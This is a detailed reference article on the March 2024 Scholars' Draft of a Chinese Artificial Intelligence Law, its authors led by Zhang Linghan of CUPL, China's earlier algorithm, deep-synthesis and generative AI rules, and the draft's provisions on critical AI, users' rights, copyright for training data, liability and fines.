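# China University of Political Science and Law and its scholars' draft of a Chinese AI law

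## Before the draft: the university, Zhang Linghan and China's AI rules up to early 2024

The Artificial Intelligence Law (Scholars' Draft Proposal) is a proposed national AI statute for China that a group of legal experts published in Beijing on 16 March 2024. Its 96 articles cover support for the AI industry, the rights of people affected by AI, the security duties of companies, government supervision and legal liability. Seven experts put their names to it, starting with Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL). It is an academic proposal with no official standing.

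English-language accounts are sometimes imprecise about who wrote the draft. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a guide for lawyers, credits it to scholars at CUPL alone, though it correctly notes that the draft has no legal effect. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported in March 2024 that the drafters came from seven universities and research institutions. CUPL's main connection to the draft is that it employs Zhang. She had spent years writing about who should be responsible for what algorithms do, and had advised the government while it wrote its first rules on the subject.

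### The university and its institutes

CUPL is a state university in Beijing that specialises in law and opened in 1952. It is a different institution from East China University of Political Science and Law in Shanghai. In October 2023, five months before the draft appeared, Zhang was a professor at CUPL's Institute of Data Law (数据法治研究院), according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023).

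Shi Jianzhong, a competition law specialist, heads the institute. His official profile, China University of Political Science and Law's *SHI Jianzhong* (2024), lists him as a vice president of the university since 2015 and as director of its Center for Competition Law. MLex's *Top China legal adviser calls for advancing AI lawmaking* (2025) describes him as a senior government adviser.

By October 2026 the institute had a second name, School of Data Law (数据法学院), and a close tie to a data law laboratory that belongs to a Ministry of Education scheme for philosophy and the social sciences. Shi directs both. That month the institute, the laboratory and two partner bodies held a symposium with participants from ten countries and the UN's trade and development agency, as Legal Daily's *聚中外法治智慧 绘数智治理蓝图* reported. The programme covered the legal conditions for trading data, prices that an algorithm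 sets for each customer, liability for AI products, the ethical risks of humanlike agents, and prosecutors' use of data tools. The laboratory also builds software. It released two tools close to Shi's original field, one for studying the rules that platforms impose and another for fair competition review, the procedure by which Chinese agencies check whether their own policies restrict competition.

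Zhang belonged to this institute but did not direct it. She later became head of CUPL's AI law institute (人工智能法研究院). A July 2026 interview by the Shanghai outlet The Paper, republished as NetEase's *法学何为｜张凌寒：法律如何回应人工智能时代的责任追问？* (2026), introduces her in that role. She probably held the post by February of that year, when Li (2026), in *Candidates for UN's AI panel include two Chinese scientists*, called her dean of CUPL's "School of Artificial Intelligence and Law", which looks like another translation of the same name. CUPL also has an older Research Centre for AI Law. According to China University of Political Science and Law's *Centre for AI Legal Studies of CUPL* (2022), the College of Comparative Law founded it in 2018, drawing on scholars from several of the university's law schools and on outside researchers.

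### Who answers for an algorithm

Zhang's early work looks at automated decisions from the position of the people they harm. In a 2018 article on commercial automated decision-making in the journal Science of Law, she argued that existing law gave little help to someone whom a company's software had refused or disadvantaged in a legally significant way, because only the company knew how the software reached its result. She proposed a right to demand an explanation of the particular decision, and then to have the company correct an error or update the data behind it.

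A right of this kind depends on individuals noticing that something has gone wrong and having the stamina to complain. In her 2019 article *The Rise, Alienation and Legal Regulation of Algorithmic Power*, Zhang argued that algorithms were no longer mere tools. Platforms use them to allocate attention and opportunities among millions of people, and governments have begun to use them too, so whoever controls the algorithm holds something close to public power. If that is right, giving users more rights over their personal data is not enough to counter that power. The law should also directly constrain whoever holds it, much as due process constrains officials.

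Zhang's article most relevant to later regulation, published in the journal Oriental Law in 2021, dealt with algorithmic accountability in the supervision of online platforms. A regulator that acts only after harm occurs has to show that the platform was at fault, and the platform can reply that a machine produced the result and nobody intended it. Zhang proposed looking for fault earlier, in the design and deployment of the system. A platform would file information about a potentially harmful algorithm with the regulator in advance. The filing would record what the company knew and what it undertook to do, so if harm followed, the regulator could judge the company's conduct against that record.

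This is a neat solution to a problem of proof, but the company writes its own filing, so the record's reliability depends on the company's candour or the regulator's technical ability to check it.

Zhang could also put such ideas to officials. A conference biography, DES's *Linghan Zhang*, lists her as an expert member of a science and technology committee of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and a member of the Ministry of Public Security's advisory committee on cybersecurity law. CERRE's *Zhang Linghan*, a short biography from a Brussels think tank, adds that she had advised for years on legislation about algorithms, platforms, data security and AI. Both ministries co-issued all three AI rules that China adopted between 2021 and 2023. Her advisory roles don't prove that any particular clause came from her, and neither biography credits her with one.

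### The seat at the United Nations

On 26 October 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres announced an advisory body on the international governance of AI. Zhang was one of two members from Chinese institutions; the other was Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. She discussed the Bletchley Declaration in Global Times' *Seeking AI cooperation within consensus* (2023). China, the United States and others had signed this statement on AI risk at a summit in Britain on 1 and 2 November.

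The body had 39 members from 33 countries, and they served in a personal capacity, so Zhang did not speak there for the Chinese government. Its final report came out in September 2024, half a year after the scholars' draft. The United Nations' *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024) summarises the problem with a count: of 193 member states, seven had joined all of seven recent international initiatives on AI governance, and 118 had joined none. The members made seven recommendations:

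- an international scientific panel to report each year on AI's capabilities and risks
- a regular policy dialogue on AI governance at the UN
- an exchange for AI standards
- a network to build up skills and computing resources in countries that lack them
- a global AI fund
- a common framework for data
- a small AI office in the UN Secretariat

The General Assembly established the first of these, the scientific panel, in August 2025, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. Guterres proposed 40 candidates in early 2026. Zhang was not one of the two Chinese scientists whom Li identified on the list, though she welcomed the panel as a source of objective assessment for policymakers. Her UN seat mattered to the draft mostly as a credential, which Global Times mentioned when introducing her as one of the leading authors.

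### Three sets of rules

China had no general AI law in early 2024, but it had binding rules on particular uses of AI. *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence*, by Zou and Lu Zhang, repeats the analyst Matt Sheehan's judgment that in 2023 China was the first country with detailed, binding regulations on some of the most common AI applications. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, led the work on all three sets of rules.

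The first, the provisions on recommendation algorithms, took effect on 1 March 2022. They govern software that ranks news feeds, suggests videos, sets prices or assigns orders to delivery riders. Providers must tell users that they use such an algorithm, publish its basic principles and main workings, and let users switch it off or receive results not based on personal traits. Article 24 also requires providers of services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people to file with the regulator within ten working days of launch. They must state the algorithm's type and field of use and submit their own assessment of it. This filing system closely resembles the one Zhang had argued for in 2021, and it likewise depends on what companies choose to report.

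The provisions on deep synthesis followed, taking effect on 10 January 2023. The term covers techniques that generate or alter text, images, sound or video, including deepfakes. Providers must conspicuously label output that could mislead the public, such as a cloned voice or a swapped face. Providers of tools for editing faces or voices must prompt users to inform the person whose face or voice is being edited and obtain that person's separate consent. The provisions also took an early step towards dividing responsibility along the supply chain by placing duties, including filing, on companies that supply the technology behind others' services.

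ChatGPT had appeared six weeks before those provisions took effect, and the regulator responded quickly, releasing draft rules on generative AI for comment in April 2023. The DigiChina Project, which translates Chinese technology policy into English, highlighted the draft's novel requirements on training data and the accuracy of generated content. These were also the hardest to meet. Providers would have had to guarantee that their training data was true, accurate, objective and diverse, and the content their models generated also had to be true and accurate. Because language models compose text from statistical patterns, no developer could honestly guarantee that their output would be true and accurate.

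The final text, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, took effect on 15 August 2023. The regulator and six other departments had softened it in several places:

| Subject | Draft of April 2023 | Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Development and use of generative AI products to serve the public in China | Services to the public in China; an express exemption for research and internal use |
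| Training data | Provider guarantees truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Provider takes effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Provider takes effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Unlawful output | Retraining within three months to prevent a repeat | Prompt removal, retraining or other correction, and a report to the regulator; no fixed deadline |
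| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where no other law sets a penalty | No fine of their own |

Most of these changes replace a duty to guarantee results with a duty to make an effort. The core political requirements remain. Output must uphold "core socialist values", and the provider is responsible, as a content producer, for what its model generates. Training data must come from lawful sources and must not infringe intellectual property. Services that can shape public opinion must still pass a security assessment and file their algorithms.

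Zhang objected to the categories used in this line of regulation. In *The Legal Status and Layered Governance of Generative AI*, published in the journal Modern Law Science in 2023, she argued that Chinese internet law sorts companies into those that supply technology, run a service or produce content, and that a generative model fits none of these categories well. She proposed separate rules for three layers: the foundation model, a large general model on which others build; the specialised model, adapted from it for a particular industry; and the application that reaches the user.

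The difference shows when a hospital's chatbot gives dangerous advice. Under the Interim Measures, the main duties fall on the "provider", which includes a company offering its model to others through a programming interface. The Measures contain little on how the company that trained the model and the company that built the chatbot should share responsibility. Under Zhang's layers, each has a separate set of duties. The layers can be hard to apply in practice, because one company may occupy all three, and adapting a model can change it so much that nobody can tell in which layer a fault arose.

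### Why a law, and why scholars wrote one

All three sets are departmental rules, which rank below the State Council's regulations and well below a law. Under China's Administrative Licensing Law, such rules cannot create a new permit requirement, and they can set only small fines. They also cannot change civil liability, because the Civil Code lets a court presume that a defendant was at fault only where a law provides for it. Licensing risky AI therefore required something higher than another set of measures from the internet regulator, and making an AI company prove after an accident that it was not at fault required a law.

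The National People's Congress passes some of China's laws, but its Standing Committee, a smaller body that legislates between the annual sessions, passes far more. A bill on a subject like AI would normally begin with the State Council, China's cabinet. A ministry or agency writes the first draft, the Ministry of Justice reviews it and consults other departments, and the State Council approves it and sends it to the Standing Committee. The Committee usually debates a bill at three sessions and publishes it for comment before voting on it, and the president then signs it into law. Each year the State Council publishes a legislative work plan listing the bills it expects to send to the Committee.

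The plan for 2023, published that June, listed an artificial intelligence law among the bills that the State Council was "preparing" to submit (预备提请). The entry was weaker than many reports suggested, because this category was looser than that of bills the State Council "intended" to submit (拟提请), and the entry came with no text or deadline.

The government had named a law but had not shown what would be in it, so legal scholars could still influence basic choices by proposing a complete text, such as whether to create a new regulator, which systems to single out and who pays for harm. According to Global Times, scholars usually produce two or three versions before an important law passes. These drafts are not part of the formal legislative procedure, and officials do not have to respond to them.

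A team led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences released a model law first, in August 2023. Zhang's group followed with its own draft on 16 March 2024, three days after the European Parliament voted to adopt the EU's AI Act. Its members presented the draft as a Chinese alternative to the EU law. Zhang told Global Times that she believed the draft gave directions for China's future AI legislation.

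## March 2024: how the draft was written and how it would regulate AI

### The drafting group

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, the draft's full text as translated by the Georgetown University think tank CSET, appear as a drafting group of seven:

- Zhang Linghan, professor at CUPL
- Yang Jianjun, professor at Northwest University of Political Science and Law
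- Cheng Ying, senior engineer at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT)
- Zhao Jingwu, associate professor at Beihang University
- Han Xuzhi, associate professor at East China University of Political Science and Law
- Zheng Zhifeng, professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law
- Xu Xiaoben, associate professor at Zhongnan University of Economics and Law

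The draft came from six universities and one research institute, CAICT, which belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. MLex's *Chinese experts produce proposal for law to balance AI development, security needs* (2024) gives the correct count, but *Scholar-Recommended AI Law Published For Consideration* (2024), a notice from the law firm Akin, credits the draft to seven law schools with support from other universities. The mistake may have started with the drafters, since Zheng later wrote loosely of "seven schools" (7校).

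The group released the draft at a conference on 16 March, according to *AI Safety in China #13*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. An institute at East China University of Political Science and Law, where Han is deputy director, posted the text on its WeChat account the same day.

Few details are available about how the draft was written. Global Times reported that all the participating scholars had earlier experience of lawmaking, and MLex reported that the government prompted them to write it. In May 2024 every drafter except Xu contributed to a symposium on AI legislation in Beihang's journal, *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024), and none of them mentioned an official request. CSET's introductory note calls the draft "a preliminary draft of China's proposed AI Law", which makes its unofficial status unclear.

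### Development first, details later

In *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?* ("What kind of AI law does China need?", 2024), Zhang argued that the law has to deal with a technology whose course nobody can predict, fit conditions in China, and help the country compete over rules as well as technology. Its aim should therefore be to promote development, and its institutions should put people at the centre. She wanted it to resemble the general part of a civil code, starting with principles and common rules and adding detail as practice matures.

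At the symposium she made the case for development more bluntly, borrowing Premier Li Qiang's line that failing to develop is the greatest insecurity. She called China a "leading chaser" (领先的追赶者) and argued that the law should therefore lighten companies' duties and leave them some room for error. The draft reflects her concern for people by placing ethics before innovation in its list of principles and giving individual rights a separate chapter.

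Cheng argued that the law was "better coarse than fine" (宜粗不宜细) because lawmakers could leave driverless cars and medical AI to later laws for those industries. But ministries, rather than the legislature, would then make many of the hard decisions. Zhou Hui, a Chinese Academy of Social Sciences researcher who presented the rival CASS Model Law in the same symposium, warned that unclear risk grades would raise companies' compliance costs and make it difficult for them to plan. This objection applies to the scholars' draft wherever it leaves a threshold to later standards.

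### Promoting the industry

The 96 articles form nine chapters: principles (Articles 1–13), promotion (14–31), users' rights (32–40), duties of developers and providers (41–57), supervision (58–68), special uses (69–77), international cooperation (78–81), legal liability (82–93), and definitions and exclusions (94–96). The promotion chapter has the most articles.

The drafters focused that chapter on computing power, algorithms and data. The state would plan and connect computing centres, encourage trading in computing power and support public platforms that smaller companies could afford to use. If a centre's operator could no longer run it, or serious risks arose there, officials at provincial level or above could appoint another operator. The state would also support research on foundation models, and officials would direct industry bodies to publish a catalogue of recommended models.

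Under the draft, governments at the provincial level and above would open more of their own records and create public data pools for AI, with fair access for small companies and individual developers. The proposal responds to a shortage of domestic data. Cheng said that most large Chinese models were trained on foreign open datasets, while domestic collections drew mainly on local government portals and major news sites.

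Article 29 offers research funding, tax credits for key projects and a preference for safe and reliable AI in government procurement. Article 26 encourages but does not require developers and providers to buy insurance, including cover for harm to third parties. Insurers could also help supervise the companies they cover. Under Article 44, an insurer may inspect the safety of what it insures if the contract allows, and may seek a higher premium or end the contract if the company neglects safety.

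The procurement preference is one of the chapter's few firm instructions. Elsewhere the chapter mostly uses verbs such as "encourage", "support" and "promote". It sets no budget or deadline, and a small company that failed to get computing time would have no obvious legal claim.

### Duties on every developer and provider

Articles 41–49 apply to systems whether or not they are risky. Before release, a company would have to assess whether its product might discriminate, how it might affect individuals and the public, whether it had gone through any required ethics review, and whether the safeguards matched the risk. The company could do this itself or hire an outside firm. It would have to repeat the assessment after any significant change and keep the report for at least three years.

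Most of these duties have precedents in Chinese law:

| Duty in the scholars' draft | Precedent |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment before release, with records for three years (Art. 42) | Security assessment of services that can shape public opinion; three-year record rule for privacy impact assessments in the Personal Information Protection Law |
| Immediate response to security incidents and prompt reports of major ones (Art. 43) | Incident reporting under the Cybersecurity Law |
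| Effective measures to improve training data (Art. 45) | Interim Measures |
| Warnings, restrictions or suspension for users who break the law (Art. 46) | Interim Measures |
| Prevention and removal of unlawful content (Art. 47) | Interim Measures |
| Invisible labels in content, and visible ones where it could mislead the public (Art. 48) | Deep synthesis provisions |

The main change is that the scholars' draft covers more than existing AI rules. Han pointed out that those rules deal with online services because the internet regulator's powers are limited to them. The draft also covers physical products such as driverless cars and surgical robots. It would apply the same duties to software that a company sells only to other businesses, which the Interim Measures exclude because they cover only services for the public.

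A company would not usually have to send its risk assessment to anyone. Officials would see it if they asked for it or carried out an inspection. This keeps the burden on companies light and still produces the kind of record Zhang had argued for in 2021, but it does little to catch a careless assessment before an accident.

Cheng wanted simpler filing and other relief for small companies, many of which knew little about the existing rules. Articles 41–49 contain no exemption for them, but Article 41 lets every company match its safeguards to the size and likelihood of the risk and the cost of dealing with it.

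### Critical AI

Heavier duties apply to critical AI, which Article 50 defines as:

- AI in critical information infrastructure, such as the systems behind power grids and banking
- AI with a significant impact on personal rights such as life, freedom and dignity
- foundation models that reach "a certain level" of computing power, parameters and scale of use
- other cases that laws and administrative regulations specify

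The clause on foundation models sets no numerical threshold, and it is unclear whether a model must reach the level on all three measures. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 computing operations, which a developer can estimate in advance. Under Article 61 of the scholars' draft, government departments would write the grading standards and adjust them as technology and its uses change. This flexibility is useful because numerical thresholds for AI go out of date quickly, but until the standards were published, a developer would have to guess whether the clause covered its model.

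Under Article 62, the state, not companies, would identify critical AI and announce the results. A provider that received notice would have seven working days to file through a national AI supervision platform. The department in charge would then have 30 working days to record the filing or ask for more material.

Developers and providers of critical AI would have to:

- plan, build and operate security measures together with the system itself
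- set up a dedicated security unit and name a person responsible for AI protection, whose contact details would be public
- assess the system at least once a year, fix any problems and report to the authorities
- tell users about security risks they discover, and give users the means to supervise the system
- prepare an emergency plan, with the option of interrupting the system if necessary
- report a merger, division or dissolution of the company

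The authorities, for their part, would evaluate critical AI regularly, make random inspections and hold emergency drills.

Much of this closely follows the State Council's 2021 regulations on critical information infrastructure, which require operators to set up a dedicated security unit, assess risks every year and report mergers. The drafters in effect applied to AI a set of rules that officials and large network operators already knew. A yearly assessment suits a power network better than a model whose developer updates it every few weeks, although the general duty to reassess after significant changes partly addresses this problem.

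Wang, Zhu and colleagues emphasise in *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China* (2025) that the extra duties begin only after designation. A company could develop and launch critical AI without prior approval unless another law required a licence. That makes it easier to enter the market, but a dangerous system could be in use before officials noticed it. The existing filing rules would alert officials to many public chatbots, but would be less likely to reveal a diagnostic system that a company sells directly to hospitals.

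In practice, a filing requirement can also become a requirement to get permission. *Regulating AI in China* (McLellan, Leung and Qu, 2024) reports that regulators do not accept generative AI filings until they are satisfied that the model is safe. The scholars' draft gives officials no express power to refuse a filing, but they could keep asking for more material. The draft also has no rule on whether the provider may continue its service while they do so.

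Cheng told Global Times that the draft regulates only critical AI, within limits, whereas the EU sorts AI into four risk levels, bans some uses and lists eight high-risk areas. The draft is broader than this suggests, because its general duties also apply to other AI, and a broad reading of "significant impact" on personal rights could cover much of the EU's high-risk list.

### Existing departments, no single regulator

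Under Article 59, "main oversight department for AI", a phrase used throughout the English translation, refers collectively to existing State Council departments and their local counterparts, not to a new agency. Each would supervise AI in its own field, writing rules for its industry, assessing risks, handling complaints and investigating violations.

Article 58 places a national coordination mechanism over them, which would work on strategy and help the departments develop rules on ethics review, data labelling, critical AI and risk grading. This arrangement uses what health or transport officials already know about their industries. It is weaker where AI falls under more than one department. Health officials and the internet regulator could both claim authority over a hospital's chatbot, or each could leave it to the other. The draft names no members of the mechanism and gives no procedure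 for settling such a dispute. It also assigns the job of identifying critical AI to "the State" without naming a department.

Cheng recognised the difficulty in the symposium, citing a British government paper on how poorly general-purpose models fit within any one regulator's powers. Cheng proposed leaving room for later institutional reform, whereas the CASS Model Law proposes a single national AI authority.

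Article 66 would let departments run regulatory pilots, in which companies test products under supervision. Departments could relax entry conditions, risk assessments, audits and legal liability for these companies. Later rules would have to specify whether the relaxed liability applies only to fines or also to compensation for people injured by a test.

### General-purpose AI and the research exclusion

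Article 77 covers general-purpose AI, the kind of system that worries AI safety researchers most. Developers would have to make it safe and trustworthy through "value alignment and other technical means". Value alignment refers to methods for making a system act in line with human values and intentions. Developers would also have to regularly assess the system's safety based on its risks and capabilities, report the results to the authorities, and make the system more transparent.

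The English heading of this article uses "AGI", which usually suggests a machine with human-level abilities. The Chinese term (通用人工智能) can also mean general-purpose AI, and Article 94 defines it as AI with broad cognitive capabilities that people can apply in multiple fields. That definition plausibly covers today's large chatbots, including models too small to count as critical AI.

Concordia AI said the draft takes frontier AI safety concerns into account. The reporting duty supports that description because it would give officials information about general-purpose systems that they might not otherwise see. But the article doesn't say how to judge whether alignment is adequate, how often assessments must take place, or what result would require a developer to stop. Officials would have to set those standards themselves or rely on their ordinary powers to order corrections and suspend a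 business after a serious violation.

Article 95 excludes AI research from the law, along with personal and family use and free and open-source AI. It leaves military AI to the Central Military Commission. Han explained in the symposium that without the research exclusion, university laboratories would have to carry out risk assessments and meet data quality duties. Han counted work as development, which the law covers, if it aims at a product or service for others, and as research if it is scientific work that produces neither.

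This line is clear enough for a university experiment but harder to apply to a company that trains a powerful model, studies it internally for months and only then decides whether to sell it. Article 95 does not define research, so the company could describe the early work as research and postpone its duties. A model can cause harm before release if someone steals it or staff use it carelessly. The pre-release assessment in Article 42 would come too late for these risks, and the duties in Article 77 would help only if officials treated the work as development.

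### Special uses

Chapter VI singles out nine uses of AI. Zheng explained that the law could address their typical problems in general terms before more specialised laws are passed. Government agencies, courts and doctors could use an AI decision only as a reference (Articles 69, 70 and 72). A judge could therefore consult a sentence proposed by an AI system but could not let the system decide the case. The draft has no specific safeguard against judges simply copying the proposed sentence.

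Article 75 requires licences for testing driverless cars on roads, selling them and using them for transport services. It also forbids developers and providers to discriminate unreasonably between other road users when the vehicle is in danger. For instance, they could not design a car to select whom to hit by age unless officials accepted a reason for the distinction.

The rules on biometrics and social credit are more permissive than Yang, one of the drafters, seems to have wanted. Article 74 allows systems such as face recognition for a specific and sufficiently necessary purpose, with a preference for other methods where they work as well. Article 76 allows AI to produce social credit scores as long as they do not infringe people's equal access to public services or their other rights. Two months after publication, Yang wrote in the symposium that legislation should prohibit certain evaluations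 of people based on their faces or fingerprints, and prevent AI systems from scoring people socially or detecting their emotions at work and in education. The draft bans none of these outright.

### Reach beyond the mainland

Article 2 extends the law to AI activities outside mainland China, including in Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, that may affect China's national security, its public interest, or the rights of people and organisations there. Han compared this with the EU's AI Act, which can apply to a foreign system if people use its output in the EU. The Chinese wording is potentially broader because it requires only a possible effect, not a sale or use in China. Enforcing the law against a company with no staff or assets in China would be difficult.

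Xu told Global Times that, under the draft, foreign companies could offer AI in China with no obligations beyond those in existing foreign investment rules. This equal treatment may make little difference in practice. When McLellan and colleagues wrote, they knew of no foreign company, including Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, that had completed the filing for generative AI in China.

In the international chapter, Article 78 commits China to help write global rules and standards, and Article 80 promises developing countries money, technology and training to narrow what the drafters call the "intelligence divide". Article 79 would let China take any countermeasures it chooses against a country that imposes discriminatory AI restrictions on Chinese citizens or organisations. The Data Security Law of 2021 has a similar clause. The drafters probably had American policy in mind, since Cheng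 listed continued US pressure among the Chinese industry's main problems.

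## March 2024: rights, training data, liability and open source in the draft

### Rights for people affected by AI

Since 2021 the Personal Information Protection Law has given people in China some protection against automated decisions. If a company uses their personal data to make such a decision and it significantly affects them, they can demand an explanation. They can also refuse a decision that software made alone. In Chapter III of their draft, Zhang and colleagues extend this protection beyond personal data and add rules for particular groups:

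| Subject | In the 2021 law | New in the scholars' draft |
|---|---|---|
| Information (Art. 33) | Who processes the data, why and how; ways to exercise one's rights | How the AI works, its limits and risks, its licence or filing details |
| Automated decisions (Art. 35) | Explanation and refusal, for individuals | The same for organisations; a fresh decision with human involvement; a right to stop using AI unless it is a basic function of the product |
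| Work (Art. 37) | No rule on dismissal by software | No punishment or dismissal based on AI alone |
| Weak digital access (Art. 38) | Special protection for the data of children under 14 | Accessible services, safeguards for minors, help for older people against online crime |
| Complaints and lawsuits (Art. 40) | Complaints procedure, reasons for a refusal, right to sue | The same for requests about AI, including requests that a provider fails to handle in time |

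Some of these additions have precedents in the 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms, which already protect minors, older people and workers whose tasks an algorithm assigns.

The right to a fresh decision is probably the most useful addition. The 2021 law lets a person refuse the software's decision but does not set out what the company must do next. Article 35 would make the provider decide again with people involved. Zhang had proposed a similar correction in 2018.

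The weakness is that Article 35 places this duty on the AI provider, who may not be the one making the decision. Suppose a bank buys scoring software and uses it to refuse a small company a loan. The company would gain a right to an explanation, which it lacks today because the 2021 law protects only individuals. But the obvious "provider" is the software vendor, who can explain the model but cannot reconsider the loan, and the bank may count only as a user. The 2021 law avoids this problem by placing the duty on whoever decides how to use the personal data.

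When signing a labour contract, employers would have to tell workers what AI they use, what it does and on what legal basis. They could not use AI to extend working hours illegally or to manage staff in ways that infringe privacy. Dismissals could not rest on AI "alone", but a manager who approves every dismissal the software recommends might still comply. Many delivery riders have no labour contract, so nobody would have to give them this information.

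Article 38 covers minors, older people, women, people with disabilities and others with weaker digital skills, but it requires a dedicated protective function only for minors. At the Beihang symposium, Zhang described it as requiring special functions for disadvantaged groups in general.

### Training on copyrighted work

Cheng complained in the symposium that intellectual property rules kept commercial data and high-quality collections, such as the academic database CNKI, out of Chinese training sets. Article 24 would loosen those rules. A developer could train a model on copyrighted data without the owner's permission and without paying if the use:

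- differs from the data's original purpose or function
- does not affect the normal use of the data
- does not unreasonably harm the owner's legitimate interests

The conditions on normal use and unreasonable harm come from the Copyright Law, which lists uses that need no permission, such as quotation and private study. AI training is not on the list. Wu Handong (2024) concluded in *数据信息分析合理性认定的版权规则* that the law could not yet exempt it. 叶, 赵 and 陆 (2026), lawyers at the firm Han Kun, warn in *AI 纠纷解决（二）* that unlicensed training very probably infringes the right of reproduction, because developers load and store works on their servers. McLellan and colleagues (2024) knew of no reported Chinese case that had decided the point.

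Most training would easily meet the condition of a different purpose. For example, people write novels for readers, while a developer uses them to extract statistical patterns. Cheng called this "transformative use", the term American courts use in fair use cases. An article on fair use for training data, *人工智能数据训练著作权合理使用法律规则路径探究* (2024), supports an exemption but argues that the American test has too many theoretical and practical flaws to transplant into Chinese law.

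The harder cases would depend on whether training harms the owner. If a publisher already sells its archive to AI companies, training is part of the archive's normal use, and letting companies train on it without paying would destroy that business. CSET's summary of the draft describes copyrighted material as usable "in most cases". That seems right for ordinary web pages but doubtful for data that owners already license for training.

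A developer relying on Article 24 would have to mark the source of the data "in a conspicuous manner". The Copyright Law similarly requires anyone who quotes a work to name its author and title. This is easy for a quotation but harder for a language model, which may train on billions of pages, many of them copied from other sites or with no named author. Its developer usually cannot tell which pages shaped a particular answer.

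The article does not specify where the mark should go. A public list of websites and datasets would be feasible and would at least help copyright owners discover that a company had used their work. Naming every author would be close to impossible. It is also unclear what happens if a developer omits the mark. A court could treat this as a breach that leads only to a fine, or decide that the developer has lost the exemption and infringed copyright in everything it used.

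Other scholars proposed different bargains:

- Cao and Fan (2024), in *生成式人工智能数据训练的合理使用规则研究*, favour a free exemption too. They argue that individual licences cannot work for such large quantities of data, and that even a compulsory licence would cost too much to run.
- Cai (2024), in *机器学习著作权法定许可的适用基础与规则构建*, would make commercial developers pay through a compulsory licence, with copyright collecting societies handling the money. Free use would remain for work with a clearly stronger public than commercial purpose.
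- Wu Handong would combine an exemption with a way for owners to reserve their rights, disclosure of the data used and appropriate compensation.

The drafters chose the option that costs developers least. Authors would get a credit but no payment and no way to opt out.

Even so, Article 24 might not give Cheng the CNKI papers. It removes the need for copyright permission, but it does not require a database to give developers access. As 叶 and colleagues explain, mass scraping of a platform can also be unfair competition if it substantially replaces the platform's service or free-rides on its data. Article 24 offers no clear defence against an unfair competition claim.

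### Ownership of what AI produces

Chinese courts had already begun to decide who owns AI output. McLellan and colleagues describe a 2023 case in which the Beijing Internet Court held that a man owned the copyright in a picture he had made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. He had written dozens of lines of prompts and adjusted the result several times. The same court had earlier refused copyright to an article that software generated automatically.

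Articles 23 and 36 of the draft follow this approach. AI output could qualify for copyright or a patent if it met the usual legal conditions, and protection would depend on how much the user contributed to the final result. Only a person or a legal entity such as a company could own the rights. Users would have to disclose whether AI had generated most of the work, though Article 36 does not make protection depend on this.

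The draft would let the user and the provider agree on who owns the output, and the user would own it if they had no clear agreement. This default gives users limited protection, because most people accept a provider's standard terms without negotiating, and those terms could name the provider as owner.

### Who pays for harm

Someone who sues for an injury in China normally has to prove the harm, its cause and the defendant's fault. Under Article 85, a person injured by ordinary AI could prove fault by showing that the provider had breached a duty in the law. For critical AI, the provider could avoid liability only by proving that it was not at fault. No legal limit on compensation would apply if the developer or provider of critical AI had acted intentionally or with gross negligence.

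This presumption of fault makes sense because the company holds the test results, design documents and incident records. It is milder than strict liability, under which even a careful company must pay damages. Hong Wu argues in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts* that calling an activity "high-risk" does not justify strict liability, and that fault should remain the general rule. The drafters' position is compatible with this, since a provider of critical AI could still avoid liability by proving that it took proper care.

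The injured person would still have to prove that the AI caused the harm, which can be the hardest part of a claim. The draft has no rules for presuming causation, although *人工智能产品责任的立法更新*, an article on AI product liability, recommends them.

Under Article 86, users are liable if their own fault causes harm. If the developer or provider also failed in its duties, it bears "corresponding" liability, but the article has no formula for dividing liability among the parties.

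Article 87 deals with users who violate someone else's rights with AI, for example by generating copies of an artist's characters. The artist could notify the provider, with initial evidence and proof of identity. The provider would have to forward the notice to the user promptly and take measures such as blocking prompts or closing the account. If it delayed, it would share liability for the additional damage. If it knew or should have known about the violation and did nothing, it would share liability with the user even without a notice.

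The drafters adapted Article 87 from the Civil Code's rules for online platforms. A platform can delete an infringing picture, but a model can produce a new one from a slightly different prompt, so blocking prompts is a weaker remedy than deletion. Article 87 also omits the Civil Code step that lets an accused user reply with evidence of innocence.

Victims could also use product liability law. Under the Civil Code, a producer is liable for a defective product even without being at fault, so victims have to prove the defect but not carelessness. Article 88 would let them choose between product liability law and the AI law where the AI provider or user is also the product's producer and seller. The choice matters most for software, because it is unclear when software counts as a product. The paper on AI product liability argues that a product need not be tangible and that even the information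 an AI system generates could qualify.

Article 89 adds punitive damages against anyone who knows of a significant safety risk and causes harm by failing to act, if the circumstances are serious. The Civil Code already allows such damages for defective products that cause death or serious injury to health. The draft would extend them to services and to other kinds of harm, but sets no amount.

Under Article 90, a company that builds on a foundation model is responsible for what it builds. The model's provider shares liability only if it knows or should know that the company is using the model illegally and fails to take the necessary measures. The model's developer must sign a contract with the company covering permitted uses, risks and liability. Cheng had argued that Chinese rules put too much liability on service providers with little control over the technology. Article 90 does little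 to correct this, because a company using someone else's model would still be liable for most failures.

Article 91 would allow injured people to claim directly from the insurer of an AI provider or user, and whoever was liable would pay any shortfall. Insurance is voluntary, so this would not help people injured by an uninsured start-up with no money. Article 92 would allow prosecutors, consumer organisations and other approved bodies to sue when unlawful provision of AI harms many people. That could help where each person's loss is too small to justify a lawsuit.

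### Fines and leniency

Officials would first warn a company that broke the law, order it to correct the problem, and confiscate any illegal income. Under Article 82, they could fine the company only if it refused to comply, and by no more than RMB 1 million. Managers and other staff directly responsible would face fines of RMB 10,000 to 100,000.

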